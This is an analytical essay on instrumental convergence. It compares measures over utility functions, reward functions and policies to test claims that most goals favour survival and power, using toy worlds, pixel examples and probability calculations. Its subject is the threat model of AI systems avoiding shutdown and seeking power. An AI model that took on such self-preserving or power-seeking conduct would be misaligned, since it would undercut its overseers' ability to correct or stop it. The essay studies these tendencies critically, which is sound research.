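# Counting policies instead of utility functions in claims about "most goals"

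## What claims about "most goals" count

Instrumental convergence is the claim that the same means, such as survival and resources, serve a wide range of goals. An agent that makes paperclips and an agent that looks for cancer cures both need to stay switched on to finish their work, and both could use more money. Steve Omohundro in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012 gave the idea its usual form. Much of the worry that advanced AI systems will seek power over people depends on this claim. If power helps with nearly any goal, developers who are unsure what goal a system has should still expect it to find power useful.

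A claim about "most goals" is a claim about quantity, but people who make it often leave the quantity vague. Bostrom wrote of "a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". Other philosophers have since written "almost any final goal", as Thorstad notes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, restates the claim in terms of probability, saying that an agent with randomly generated final goals would more likely than not pursue the means in question. But there are infinitely many possible goals, so "most" has no meaning until someone decides what share of the total each part of the collection counts for, and different choices can give opposite answers.

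One proposal is to count an agent's possible policies or behaviours instead of its possible goals. No single paper introduced it or states it in full. Parts of it appear in theorems about optimal agents, internet forum discussions and a handful of philosophical papers, so anyone who wants to judge the proposal has to piece it together first.

### States, histories and policies

A *state* is what the world is like at one time. For a warehouse robot with an off switch, the state at noon might be forty boxes on the shelves, three on the floor and the robot running. A *history* is one complete run of events, such as the robot's whole working day. An *observation history* lists only what the agent saw, such as the robot's camera images from that day. An *action-observation history* also lists what the agent did, so two days with identical images but different motor commands have different action-observation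 histories.

A *policy* is a complete rule for what an agent does in every situation it could meet, including those it never reaches. *Behaviour* is only the history that a policy actually brings about. Two warehouse robots that differ only in how they would respond to a fire have different policies, but their behaviour is the same on a day without a fire. Tarsney calls this kind of complete rule a "strategy", which specifies a choice for every point in a decision tree where the agent might have to choose.

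A *utility function* assigns numbers to outcomes, which may be states or histories, with higher numbers for better outcomes. "As many boxes as possible on the right shelves at closing time" is a state-based goal because it depends only on the state of the world at one time. "Fill the orders in the sequence in which they arrived" is a history-based goal, because the warehouse at closing time looks the same whichever order went out first. A goal that subtracts a point for every left turn of the wheels, whatever the camera shows, is also history-based, with actions included in the history.

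"Most" is relative to a *measure*, a rule that gives each set of goals or policies its share of the total. Suppose the robot can end the day off, in the north bay or in the south bay. Its owner ranks these outcomes by assigning them the numbers 3, 2 and 1, which allows six utility functions. "Off" ranks highest in two of them, and one of the bays ranks highest in the other four. If each function gets an equal share, two thirds of these goals favour staying on. Now suppose that owners tend to like their robots off at night, so each of the two functions that rank "off" highest gets a quarter of the total and each of the other four gets an eighth. The goals that favour staying on then have only half the weight, which is not a majority, even though the robot and the warehouse are the same as before.

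*Power-seeking* means choosing what keeps more future outcomes within reach. A robot seeks power in this sense when it rolls away from a hand reaching for its switch, or when it charges its battery before a long shift. In the simplest of Tarsney's formal versions, one position gives an agent more power than another if it offers every probability distribution over outcomes that the other offers, plus others. In a slightly idealised case, surviving gives an agent more power than being destroyed, because a destroyed agent has only one such distribution left and a surviving agent could get the same one by doing nothing. Tarsney proves that an agent with random goals is strictly more likely to choose the more powerful position. The result has limited scope because most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others, so neither option includes everything the other offers.

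### The theorem about most reward functions

The best-known count of goals comes from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021. They studied finite worlds in which an agent collects a reward at every step, and the reward depends only on the agent's current state. A *reward function* lists the reward for each state, so it is a state-based goal. They proved that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. Suppose one action leads to a part of the world whose possible futures include a relabelled copy of all the futures that a rival action offers, and the agent can reach neither part in any other way. Then, across all the ways of reassigning the same rewards to different states, the first action is optimal at least as often as its rival.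 For agents that maximise their average reward over the long run, a looser symmetry is enough. Shutdown is usually a single state with no exit, whereas an agent that stays on can settle in many different places, so optimal policies for these agents tend to avoid shutdown. In Pac-Man, most reward functions make it optimal not to walk straight into a ghost, even though most of them look nothing like the game's own score.

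In the warehouse, if a utility function puts "off" at the top, swapping its number for "off" with its number for the north bay gives a utility function on which staying on is best. Swapping with the south bay gives another. Each of the two functions that favour "off" therefore has two counterparts that favour staying on. All four counterparts are different, which gives the earlier count of four against two. With a thousand bays, each function that favours "off" would have a thousand counterparts.

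"Most" has a precise and rather narrow meaning in the theorem. Turner and colleagues take any one reward function, form all its permutations and count each permutation once. This avoids having to count an infinite set, because a finite world allows only finitely many permutations. Tarsney avoids the problem by instead allowing any probability distribution over utility functions that meets three conditions meant to express ignorance. Every arrangement of a given set of utilities across the outcomes must be equally likely, no sizeable region of possible goals can have probability zero, and total indifference between all outcomes must have probability zero. Both approaches treat a goal and its rearranged versions equally, and this produces the majority.

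It is also the part that needs defending. Turner and colleagues concede in a footnote that people may be more likely to specify some permutations than others, and later add that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They also caution that learned policies are rarely optimal and that their results do not prove that superintelligent systems will seek power.

Another weakness Thorstad identifies is the division of the world into states. Suppose the single shutdown state is replaced with Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can enter but never leave. Each state in Dreamland is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If the network is large enough, the theorem now favours Dreamland over staying in the world, and by the same reasoning as before, most agents would go in and stay there. If we accept that conclusion, designers have an easy fix for the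 shutdown problem. We could instead reply that a sophisticated agent would see the sheep-counting states as much alike and value them alike. That reply is sensible, but it requires us to stop treating all permutations equally.

### Why count policies

The case for counting something other than goals starts from an example that Rohin Shah, one of Turner's co-authors on the theorem, gave in 2018. Shah considered a robot that only twitches at random. The robot has no aim, not even to twitch as much as possible, which would give it a reason to guard its power supply. Yet some utility function over histories ranks the robot's exact sequence of twitches highest, and the robot maximises that function perfectly. The same construction works for any behaviour. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, which credits Shah, states the point for a single history.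 Whatever an agent has done, it could have had a utility function that rates that history above every other.

Shah was arguing against the view that consistent choices alone show that a system is pursuing goals in any alarming sense. But the observation is also a problem for anyone counting utility functions, because the result depends on which ones they include. If every function over action-observation histories is a goal, then "most goals" includes a goal for every pattern of twitching, and Turner has shown that the majority favoring survival can then disappear. The majority returns if only state-based goals count. The definition of a utility function doesn't settle which class is right, so people who expect power-seeking to be common and people who expect it to be rare can each find a count that supports their view.

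Policies at least describe what an agent does. They also avoid a redundancy in utility functions. Doubling every number in a utility function, or adding ten to each, doesn't change what the agent does, so infinitely many utility functions correspond to a single policy. In a world with finitely many situations and actions, there are only finitely many deterministic policies, so they can simply be counted.

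One of Thorstad's distinctions gives a further reason to try counting policies, though Thorstad does not propose it. Power can help with many goals without many agents pursuing it. Money would help Thorstad with many things, yet Thorstad would not rob a bank for it, even with no risk of getting caught, because other values weigh against the robbery. A count of goals concerns what would be useful, and drawing conclusions about conduct from it takes extra steps, including the assumption that AI systems have goals and optimise them. A count of policies concerns conduct directly but leaves out the reasons for it, so a policy that avoids the off switch in order to make paperclips counts the same as one that avoids it by luck.

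Counting policies still requires a measure. Turner's later essay *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* argues this against people who say that danger lies in the space of plans itself, whatever the AI is like. Turner uses "psychology" to mean anything that affects how an AI computes its next action. A claim that most plans are dangerous, Turner argues, is always a claim about which plans are likely under some distribution. Giving all plans equal weight, or giving longer plans less weight, assumes something about how AIs select plans. One commenter replied that "psychology" in this sense amounts to "the prior over policies", meaning the weights that policies carry before anyone has watched the agent act. That is close to the proposal to count policies, and it leaves open what the weights should be. Equal weights are the easiest to calculate with, though critics doubt that they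 describe any real AI. One might instead favour simpler policies, keep only the policies that succeed at some task, or ask which policies training produces.

### A world of fifty steps

The effect of each choice is easiest to see in a world small enough to describe completely. This one is deterministic and lasts for 50 steps. At each step the agent takes one of 10 actions, numbered 0 to 9, and then observes something. Action 0 switches the agent off for good. From then on it sees only "off", and its actions change nothing. While the agent is on, action 1 shows it the numeral 1, action 2 shows it the numeral 2, and so on up to 9.

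The agent keeps taking actions after shutdown, but these are like commands to a motor with no current. The rules include them because they separate observation histories from action-observation histories. Suppose two agents both take actions 3, 7 and 0, and then one takes action 4 at every remaining step while the other takes action 5. Both see 3, then 7, then "off" until the end, so they share an observation history, but their action-observation histories differ from the fourth step on.

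A state in this world is what the agent currently sees, either one of the nine numerals or "off". "Finish on a 7" is a state-based goal, and "See every numeral at least once" is a history-based goal without actions. "Take action 0 first and action 4 at every later step" makes sense as a goal only if histories include actions, because the agent would see the same thing whatever it did after the first step. A policy specifies an action for every possible record of actions and observations. Even a policy that takes action 0 first specifies what the agent would have done next if it had taken action 3.

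This world has no people, money or rivals, so the only power available comes from staying on. Seeking it means taking any action except 0. We can ask whether an agent does this at the first step, where the theorem about reward functions compares survival with shutdown, or at all fifty steps.

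## How a count of goals becomes a count of policies

Anyone who counts goals also counts policies, even unintentionally, because the weight on each goal passes to the policy that scores best under it. Each of the warehouse robot's three outcomes ranks first in two of its six utility functions. If the functions have equal weight and the robot does whatever scores best, then shutting down, going north and going south each get a third. If the weights instead reflect an owner who tends to like robots off at night, the same sum gives a half to shutting down and a quarter to each bay.

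The general recipe is to draw a utility function at random from some distribution, call it D, and find the policy that does best by it. The weight of a policy is then the share of utility functions for which it is optimal:

weight of policy π = probability that π is optimal for u, when u is drawn from D

Together these weights form the *induced measure*. Turner and colleagues use nearly the same quantity, the "optimality probability" of an action, which is the probability that a reward function drawn from D has at least one optimal policy that takes that action. This probability depends heavily on D. If D puts all its weight on one reward function that gives reward in only a single state, the action leading to that state has probability one and an action leading away from it has probability zero.

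It also depends on how far ahead the agent looks. An agent that cares only about its very next reward moves to whichever neighbouring state has the highest reward. If the rewards are independent draws from one distribution, each neighbour is equally likely to be that state, however many places it leads on to. The number of onward options matters only when the agent also cares about later rewards. Beal and Smith found this effect in a chess engine that scored positions with random numbers, which still played better when it searched more moves ahead. The highest of many random numbers is more likely to be in a branch with many positions, so the deeper search favoured positions with more legal moves, which are an advantage in real chess.

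### Ties and duplicates

The definition of optimality probability includes the words "at least one" because of ties. Suppose an owner wants the robot on and doesn't care which bay it ends up in. Going north and going south are both optimal, and Turner and colleagues give both full credit. That works for comparing two actions, but the credits can add up to more than one. To get a proper measure, we have to divide the credit between the tied actions, for instance equally. Ties between outcomes matter little if utilities come from a continuous range, because two independent draws from the interval between 0 and 1 are equal with probability zero.

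Ties between policies are harder to remove. If two robots differ only in their response to a fire that never comes, any goal that makes one of them optimal makes the other optimal too. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) makes the general point that if a policy never reaches some state, changing what it would do there doesn't affect how often it visits any state or takes any action, so its score stays the same under every reward function. We could treat the two robots as a single behaviour, split their weight between them, or require an optimal policy to make the best choice in every situation, including those it never reaches. These options give different measures over policies but the same measure over behaviour.

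Many utility functions also share one policy. For example, rescaling a function's numbers leaves the policy unchanged, and so does reordering the outcomes ranked below the first. An owner who ranks the outcomes off, north, south and an owner who ranks them off, south, north both want the robot off.

A less obvious example is *reward shaping*, which programmers use to speed up learning by adding hints to a reward function. The programmer assigns each state s a number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward whenever the agent moves from s to s′. Here γ is the discount factor, a number below one that multiplies rewards for each step of delay. Entering a state s′ adds γΦ(s′), and leaving it one step later subtracts Φ(s′). The extra step of discounting multiplies the second amount by γ, so the two cancel exactly. Over a whole run, only −Φ of the starting state is left. This is the same for every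 policy from that start, so the hints change the reward function without changing which policy is best. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* uses this to show that, in a world with S states, knowing the exact score of every policy still leaves at least S − 1 numbers in the reward function undetermined.

An optimal policy gives less information about the reward function than the scores of all policies do. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) considers a policy that, in each state, takes each optimal action some of the time, so that an observer could learn the full set. Even this policy determines the reward function only up to changes that leave the optimal actions the same, so an observer can't recover one particular goal from it. The induced measure doesn't require recovering that goal, because a policy's weight is the combined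 share of all the goals that lead to it.

### A utility function for every policy

Could some policies get no weight because no goal makes them optimal? If goals can depend on actions as well as observations, the answer is no. Shah's 2018 argument included a general construction. Take any policy and define

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows the policy earns one point at every step. In a run of fixed length, any agent that departs from it earns less.

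Shah had seen the idea before, and pointed to *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), in which Leike, Krueger and colleagues used a version of it for a more hopeful purpose. They proposed training AI systems on reward functions learned from human feedback, and wanted to show that a suitable reward function exists. Let H be the set of histories in which the system behaves as its user intends. If H isn't empty, intended behaviour is optimal under a reward function that gives a reward every few steps if and only if the history so far belongs to H. As Leike and colleagues acknowledged, this doesn't show that anyone could learn such a function from a realistic amount of data.

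One of that paper's authors corrected Shah, pointing out that utility has to stay at 0 after any deviation, or the agent may deviate to collect more points later. Suppose a run can last 50 steps but the agent can end it early, and the policy ends it at step three, earning three points. An agent that refuses to stop loses the third point, then follows the policy's instructions for the 47 remaining steps and finishes with 49. Disobeying the policy therefore scores higher than following it, even though the utility function was supposed to make the policy best. If a deviation forfeits all later points, the disobedient agent finishes with only two, and the policy scores highest. Shah agreed, and explained that the original version had assumed runs that go on forever, for which both versions work.

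The correction has a small drawback. After a deviation, the corrected function gives 0 whatever the agent does, so it picks out the behaviour the policy produces but not the policy's instructions for situations off that path. In a finite run, we can avoid both this problem and the one the correction fixes by keeping the original rule and making each step's point worth half as much as the one before. A deviation then loses more than the agent could gain from all later steps, so following the policy is best from every situation.

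With one such function for each policy, it is easy to reproduce any distribution over policies. To give a twitching policy a weight of 0.7 and a paperclip-making policy a weight of 0.3, draw the twitching policy's utility function with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. The same method works for any list of deterministic policies and any weights. (A policy that rolls dice is a mixture of deterministic ones. Its score is an average of theirs, so it can never be the only best policy, but we can reproduce it by giving weights to its ingredients.)

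So any distribution over policies is induced by some distribution over utility functions on action-observation histories. For goals of this kind, people who disagree about whether to count goals or policies are disagreeing about which weights to use. Without the weights, we can't predict anything about an agent's behavior from the fact that it has such a goal.

Goals over final states can't single out every policy. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* looks at agents that care only about the final state of a deterministic world. Suppose a robot can get from any place to any other in one step, and its policy is always to stay where it is. Staying in the north bay is optimal only if the north bay is at least as good as the south bay, and staying in the south bay is optimal only if the reverse is true, so the two must be equally good. The same goes for every pair of places. The policy is therefore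 optimal only if all final states are equally good, in which case every other policy is optimal too. The essay adds that this restriction disappears if goals can also reward what happens at earlier steps, since a goal can then reward each move the policy makes.

Turner and colleagues have a similar example for agents that collect a state-based reward at every step. Suppose an agent could stay in either of two states but moves back and forth between them forever. No state-based reward function makes alternating the only optimal policy. If one state gives more reward, the agent should stay there, and if both give the same reward, staying put does just as well. With rewards drawn from a continuous range, the alternating policy gets a weight of zero. Counting state-based goals therefore excludes some policies before anyone chooses weights.

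### Turner's world of pixels

How much weight survival gets also depends on the kind of goal, which Turner worked out in a simple deterministic world. An agent watches a black-and-white image of n by n pixels for 50 steps and chooses one pixel to flip at each step. If it flips the first pixel at the first step, it "dies", meaning its later choices have no effect on what it sees. If it starts with any other pixel, it keeps control for the whole run. Turner asked whether goals tend to favour starting with the second pixel over starting with the first.

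A dead agent can see only one series of images, or observation history. An agent that starts with the second pixel has 49 more choices, each among the n² pixels of an n-by-n image, and every series of choices produces a different observation history. If the image is 100 pixels wide and 100 high, that makes 10,000⁴⁹, or 10¹⁹⁶, histories. If a utility function over observation histories ranks the death history highest, swapping that history's utility with that of any history available after the second pixel gives a variant on which survival is better. As in the warehouse, each swap gives a different variant. Turner's result is that for every utility function over observation histories, at least 10¹⁹⁶/(10¹⁹⁶ + 1) of its permuted variants favour the second pixel at least as much as the first. For T steps, the fraction is (n²)ᵀ⁻¹/((n²)ᵀ⁻¹ + 1).

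To convey the size of this, Turner noted that two atoms picked at random from the universe are about 10¹¹⁷ times more likely to be the same atom than a random utility function is to favour dying. Turner accepted, when a reader asked, that this comparison assumes all the variants are equally likely, though the fraction itself is only a count and involves no probabilities.

The method also covers a partial loss of control. Suppose that flipping the first pixel leaves the agent alive but able to flip only two pixels from then on. It can then bring about 2⁴⁹ observation histories, or about 5.6 × 10¹⁴. Turner estimated that 10¹⁸² copies of this set fit into the set available after the second pixel, and gave the fraction as 10¹⁸²/(10¹⁸² + 1). Exact division gives about 1.8 × 10¹⁸¹ copies, but the error makes no practical difference.

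The majority disappears when utility can also depend on actions. A dead agent still chooses a pixel at every step, so two dead runs with different choices can have different utilities even though the screen doesn't respond. There are 10¹⁹⁶ runs that begin with the first pixel and 10¹⁹⁶ that begin with the second. Turner's permutation pairs each run in one set with a run in the other and swaps their utilities. This turns a utility function that strictly favours the first pixel into one that strictly favours the second, and vice versa, so equally many variants strictly favour each. The same holds for any two opening actions, so none has an advantage, and Turner concluded that optimal behaviour for such goals tends to look like random twitching.

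Suppose we draw a utility for each action-observation history independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Relabelling the actions at any one decision point doesn't change the distribution of utility functions, and we can turn any policy into any other by relabelling at enough decision points. The induced measure therefore gives all policies the same weight, provided that we ask for the best choice from every situation and not only from those the agent reaches. In a deterministic world, drawing one of these goals at random amounts to drawing a policy at random with equal weights. In the earlier example world, where the agent has ten numbered actions instead of a screen of pixels, each opening action, including action 0, which switches the agent off, would be best for a tenth of these goals.

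State-based rewards fall in between. For this comparison, Turner shrank the image to two pixels by two. An agent that survives the first step can still bring about 4⁴⁹ observation histories, which Turner rounds to 10²⁹. Turner then supposed that the agent is rewarded for its current state at each step, stays in its final state forever, and maximises its average reward, so only the final state matters. By Turner's count, survivors can reach 16 final images and dead agents can reach one, so 16/17 of the variants of any reward function favour not dying at the first step.

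Taken literally, the rules allow only eight of the sixteen final images, because the number of flips is fixed and each flip changes whether the number of black pixels is odd or even. The fraction should then be 8/9. Either way, it is far below the fraction for observation histories, because there are exponentially fewer final images than series of images.

| What utility depends on (2 × 2 image, 50 steps) | Outcomes open after dying | Outcomes open after surviving | Share favouring survival, as Turner gives it | Turner's description of instrumental convergence |
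|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and observations | 4⁴⁹ | 4⁴⁹ | no majority | nonexistent |
| Observations only | 1 | 4⁴⁹ | 10²⁹/(10²⁹ + 1) | strong |
| Current state, averaged over time | 1 | 16 | 16/17 | moderate |

Turner concluded that a random utility function over observation histories might produce a much more dangerous agent than a random reward function over states. But the first two rows of the table differ only slightly. As Turner noted, we can turn a goal over action-observation histories into a goal over observation histories by including the agent's last action in its next observation. If a corner of the screen kept displaying the agent's choices after its death, there would no longer be a huge majority of goals that favor survival, even though the agent would have the same control over the rest of the screen.

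These fractions also assume that agents act optimally. In later work, Turner and Tadepalli relaxed this assumption by studying decision-making rules ranging from optimal to random, including rules that learn from their surroundings. They found that many of these rules are "retargetable", which roughly means that changing the target can change what the rule chooses. Retargetability is enough to produce tendencies to seek power, because the swaps rely on choices following the numbers when the numbers move, and a rule can do that without being optimal. Even so, Turner wrote in 2023 that the pixel argument, though correct in its narrow technical claims, was practically irrelevant to alignment, because real policies aren't optimal and the reward functions used in training aren't goals.

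### From utility numbers to preferences

Someone who distrusts utility numbers might want to count preferences directly. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences between lotteries satisfy four axioms ranks those lotteries by their expected utility under some utility function. A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. The first axiom is that the agent can compare any two lotteries. The second is that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C. The third is that if B lies between A and C in its preferences, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. The fourth is that if it prefers A to B, it still does when we mix the same proportion of any third lottery into both. The utility function is unique apart from its zero point and scale.

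Turner used this to show that the proportions are the same for preference orderings as for utility functions. Suppose the warehouse owner prefers north to south and south to off. Swapping the labels "north" and "off" gives an ordering that prefers off to south and south to north. If we also swap the utilities of north and off in the owner's utility function, the resulting function represents the new ordering. This also works for lotteries, because relabelling a lottery's outcomes changes its expected utility in the same way as moving the numbers in the utility function. Each relabelled ordering therefore corresponds to one relabelled utility function, if we ignore differences of scale and zero point. If 16 in 17 variants of a utility function favour survival, so do 16 in 17 variants of the matching preference ordering.

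This bears on the dispute where Shah's construction first came up, over whether an agent with consistent preferences must be pursuing goals in an alarming sense. If outcomes are action-observation histories, Shah was right that we can't predict anything about what the agent will do from consistency alone. Turner argued that if outcomes are instead states or observation histories, consistency is some evidence that the agent will try to stay alive and keep its options open. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the relabelled orderings are, which the axioms don't determine.

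### When outcomes depend on luck

In the pixel world, every choice has a guaranteed result. Swapping is harder when results depend on chance, because no relabelling turns a coin toss between two outcomes into a single guaranteed outcome. When a reader raised this, Turner agreed that the argument then needs a further symmetry between the options. For goals over action-observation histories, Turner expected chance to make no interesting difference, but left the details open.

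Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds that it does make a modest difference. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires assign a number to every way the world might turn out. We know nothing about these desires, so we treat the numbers as random draws. They all have the same expected value, each is as likely to be above that value by a given amount as below it by the same amount, and each is independent of the others. Sia then picks the option with the highest expected utility. Gallow concentrates on decisions in which no two options could lead to the same outcome, for example because a full description of the outcome includes what Sia chose. Goals in these decisions closely resemble goals over action-observation histories.

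Gallow proves that if Sia has only two options, each is equally likely to be the better one, even if one is a sure thing and the other a gamble. With three or more options, a sure thing is more likely than a gamble to be the best. A sure thing gets its utility from a single random draw, while a gamble gets a weighted average of several draws, and averages tend to be closer to the middle. A sure thing is also more likely to be the worst option, but that doesn't matter when Sia is looking for the best.

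Gallow measures how little an option leaves to chance by squaring the probability of each outcome, adding up the squares and taking the square root. A sure thing scores 1 and an even coin toss about 0.71. If the outcomes' utilities are all drawn from the same normal distribution, an option with a higher score is more likely to be best. In one of Gallow's illustrations, three options that leave different amounts to chance have about a 38, 33 and 29 per cent chance of being best.

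We can check the effect by hand in a small case. Sia can have outcome A for certain, outcome B for certain, or a coin toss between C and D. All four utilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Suppose the coin toss has an expected utility of t. The probability that A is worth less than t is t, and the same is true of B, so the toss beats both with probability t². We now need the average of t². Since t is the mean of two uniform draws, its own mean is 1/2 and its variance is 1/24, and the average of a square is the variance plus the square of the mean:

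1/24 + 1/4 = 7/24

The coin toss is best about 29 per cent of the time, not a third, and A and B are each best about 35 per cent of the time. If the four utilities are drawn from a normal distribution instead of a uniform one, the coin toss is best about 30 per cent of the time. With uniform utilities, a gamble that spreads its probability evenly over k outcomes has a 1/4 + 1/(12k) chance of being best, which approaches a quarter from above as k grows. This agrees with another of Gallow's results, that with n options of this kind, none has a probability of being best below 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, which is a quarter for three options.

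So treating goals over action-observation histories equally gives policies equal weight in a deterministic world, but not in every world. When the weights are unequal, it is hard to tell whether they favor survival or count against it. Gallow points out that if Sia is a new and disruptive kind of agent, keeping Sia alive may leave more to chance than ending Sia's life would.

If Sia's desires are random, Sia also tends to favour options that lead to further choices. In another of Gallow's examples, Sia can take a prize each day or wait for the next day's prize, and taking one ends the game. If there are ten prizes, and Sia's liking for each is an independent draw from the same distribution, the first prize is the favourite a tenth of the time, so Sia waits on the first day nine times in ten. For the same reason, Sia tends to preserve its own desires. Suppose that changing them would lead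 Sia to pick a, while keeping them leaves a choice between a and b. Keeping them is better whenever Sia likes either of the two outcomes it could then choose more than the outcome of changing them. This happens two times in three if Sia's liking for each of the three outcomes is an independent draw from the same distribution.

In the prize game, most desires Sia could have favour staying in the game, even though they can depend on Sia's actions. This seems to contradict Turner's finding that there is no instrumental convergence when goals include actions, but the two treat what happens after the end differently. Turner's dead agent keeps choosing pixels, and each series of idle choices counts as a separate outcome with its own utility. Sia has no choices left once the game ends. If we ended Turner's runs at death, only one run would begin with the first pixel, and most goals that include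 actions would again favour survival. Turner's finding therefore depends on giving separate utilities to commands that do nothing.

Gallow also warns against reading a preference for further choices as a preference for staying alive. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game and guarantees survival, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death. If Sia plays and survives, Sia faces the same choice again. Many more plans begin with roulette than with the safe option, so an agent with random desires that commits to a plan at the start will probably play roulette.

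## Counting every policy equally

In a deterministic world, drawing a random goal over action-observation histories amounts to drawing a random policy, so we can draw the policy directly. In the fifty-step world, we can roll a ten-sided die once for each situation the agent could meet and record the result as its action there. Every deterministic policy is then equally likely.

To stay on for the whole run, the agent needs an action other than 0 in each of the fifty situations it reaches. Each roll supplies one with probability 9/10, and the rolls are independent, so the share of policies that survive is

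0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.00515,

or about one in 194. Most of the others shut down early. After six steps 53 per cent of policies are still running, and after seven steps 48 per cent are. Including policies that themselves roll dice doesn't change the result. If we draw their probabilities separately for each situation, in a way that treats the ten actions alike, their average chance of surviving is again 0.9⁵⁰.

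So whether power-seeking is common under equal weights depends on how long the agent has to continue it. Nine policies in ten stay on at the first step, but only one in 194 stays on for all fifty steps.

### The base rate of random action

Turner described instrumental convergence as nonexistent for goals over action-observation histories. For these goals, any two particular actions are equally likely to be best, so action 0 is best as often as action 7. A reader could easily mistake this for even odds between survival and shutdown, which would give 50 per cent both for surviving the first step and for surviving to the end. The correct figure for the first step is 90 per cent, because nine of the ten actions avoid shutdown. The figure for surviving to the end is 0.5 per cent, because that requires avoiding the shutdown action fifty times in a row.

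Without instrumental convergence, we are left with the base rate at which an agent acting at random avoids the switch. This rate varies a great deal between worlds. In Turner's pixel world, with 10,000 pixels, only one opening move kills the agent and no later move does, so a random policy survives 99.99 per cent of the time. If our example world had 1,000 actions instead of ten, with still only one off switch, 95 per cent of policies would survive all fifty steps. With just two actions, one of them the off switch, about one policy in 10¹⁵ would survive.

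The base rate also depends on what we count as a separate action. Suppose an engineer fits the agent with a second motor, and either motor can carry out actions 1 to 9. There are now nineteen actions, and eighteen of them keep the agent on. The share of policies that survive rises thirteenfold to (18/19)⁵⁰, or 6.7 per cent, although the agent can't bring about anything new. Thorstad's Dreamland showed a similar problem with the freedom to divide up states.

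Whether policies have memory matters even more. The clerk's policies can respond to a 7 in one way if a 3 came before it and in another way if a 5 did. If a policy can use only the numeral now on the screen, it has ten situations to deal with, the start and the nine numerals, and there are 10¹⁰ such policies. An agent following one of them is safe once it sees a numeral for the second time, because from then on it repeats the same cycle. For example, a policy that starts with 3, answers 3 with 7 and answers 7 with 3 will alternate between the two numerals until the run ends.

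An agent like this shuts down only if it reaches action 0 before it repeats a numeral. It does so at the first step with probability 1/10, at the second with probability 9/10 × 1/10, and at the third with probability 9/10 × 8/10 × 1/10, where 8/10 is the chance that the second numeral is neither 0 nor a repeat of the first. All ten terms add up to 36.6 per cent. The other 63.4 per cent of memoryless policies avoid shutdown, compared with 0.5 per cent of policies that can use the whole record. Both counts weight every policy equally, so the entire difference comes from which policies they include.

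### Avoiding the switch in every situation

Many of the policies that survive do so by luck. One might press 3, 7, 2 and so on to the end of the run, but switch itself off if a key stuck once and entered a 4 instead of the 3. People who worry about power-seeking are usually concerned with more robust behavior, such as an agent that avoids the off switch in any situation.

To see how rare that is, we have to count situations. There is one before the first step. Before the second step there are nine in which the agent is still on, one for each harmless action it could have taken, and before the third there are 81. Over the whole run the total is

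1 + 9 + 9² + … + 9⁴⁹ = (9⁵⁰ − 1)/8 ≈ 6.4 × 10⁴⁶.

The clerk has to roll something other than 0 for every one of them. A run of only three steps has 91 such situations, and the chance of avoiding 0 in all of them is 0.9⁹¹, or about one in 14,600. By comparison, 73 per cent of policies survive three steps along their own path. For fifty steps, the share of policies that avoid 0 in every situation has about 2.9 × 10⁴⁵ zeros after the decimal point.

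A milder test requires the agent to stay on even if it is forced once to take a different harmless action. The policy then needs safe instructions for the 50 situations on its own path and for every situation that could follow a single forced action. A forced action at step t can be any of eight, and each leaves 50 − t situations after it, which adds 9,800 situations over all 50 steps. The share of policies with safe instructions in all 9,850 is 0.9⁹⁸⁵⁰, or about one in 5 × 10⁴⁵⁰.

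These numbers have little to do with shutdown. Policies that avoid action 7 in every situation are exactly as rare as policies that avoid action 0 in every situation, because each action is drawn independently and the draws almost never produce a consistent habit. Consistency is far more common among memoryless policies. They have only ten situations to get right, and 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent, avoid the switch in all of them. So an equal count over unrestricted policies makes a robust aversion to shutdown look nearly impossible, but it would do the same for any other robust tendency, including shutting down when asked.

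### Counting effects instead

A tenth of all policies start by switching the agent off. Their instructions for later steps vary enormously, but none of them affects what the agent sees. If we are interested in what policies do to the world, we may want to count this tenth as a single effect.

Observation histories are one way of doing that. An agent that stays on sees one of nine numerals at each step, which makes 9⁵⁰ histories in which it survives. An agent that switches itself off at step k sees k − 1 numerals and then "off" until the end, which makes 9ᵏ⁻¹ histories. Adding these up over all fifty steps gives (9⁵⁰ − 1)/8, the same sum as before. The share of histories in which the agent survives is therefore

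9⁵⁰ ÷ [9⁵⁰ + (9⁵⁰ − 1)/8] ≈ 1 ÷ (1 + 1/8) = 8/9.

Only one of about 5.8 × 10⁴⁷ histories starts with shutdown. We could also count just the final observations. There are ten, the nine numerals and "off", so 9/10 of them mean survival.

| What has equal weight | Share that stays on for all 50 steps |
|---|---|
| Policies with full memory, judged by what happens | 0.5% |
| Policies with full memory, required to avoid action 0 in every situation | practically zero |
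| Memoryless policies, judged by what happens | 63% |
| Memoryless policies, required to avoid action 0 in every situation | 35% |
| Action-observation histories | 0.5% |
| Observation histories | 89% (8/9) |
| Final observations | 90% (9/10) |

Action-observation histories give the same answer as policies with full memory. There are 10⁵⁰ possible series of actions, including idle commands after shutdown, and 9⁵⁰ of them, about 0.5 per cent, never include a 0. If we stop distinguishing histories that differ only in those idle commands, the surviving share rises to 89 per cent. Under equal weights for policies, the observation history that shows "off" from the first step has a weight of 1/10, while each surviving history has a weight of 10⁻⁵⁰, which is 10⁴⁹ times smaller. Counting observation histories gives them all the same weight. The gap between the two shares widens as the number of steps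 T grows, since 0.9ᵀ shrinks towards zero while the share of observation histories stays at about 8/9.

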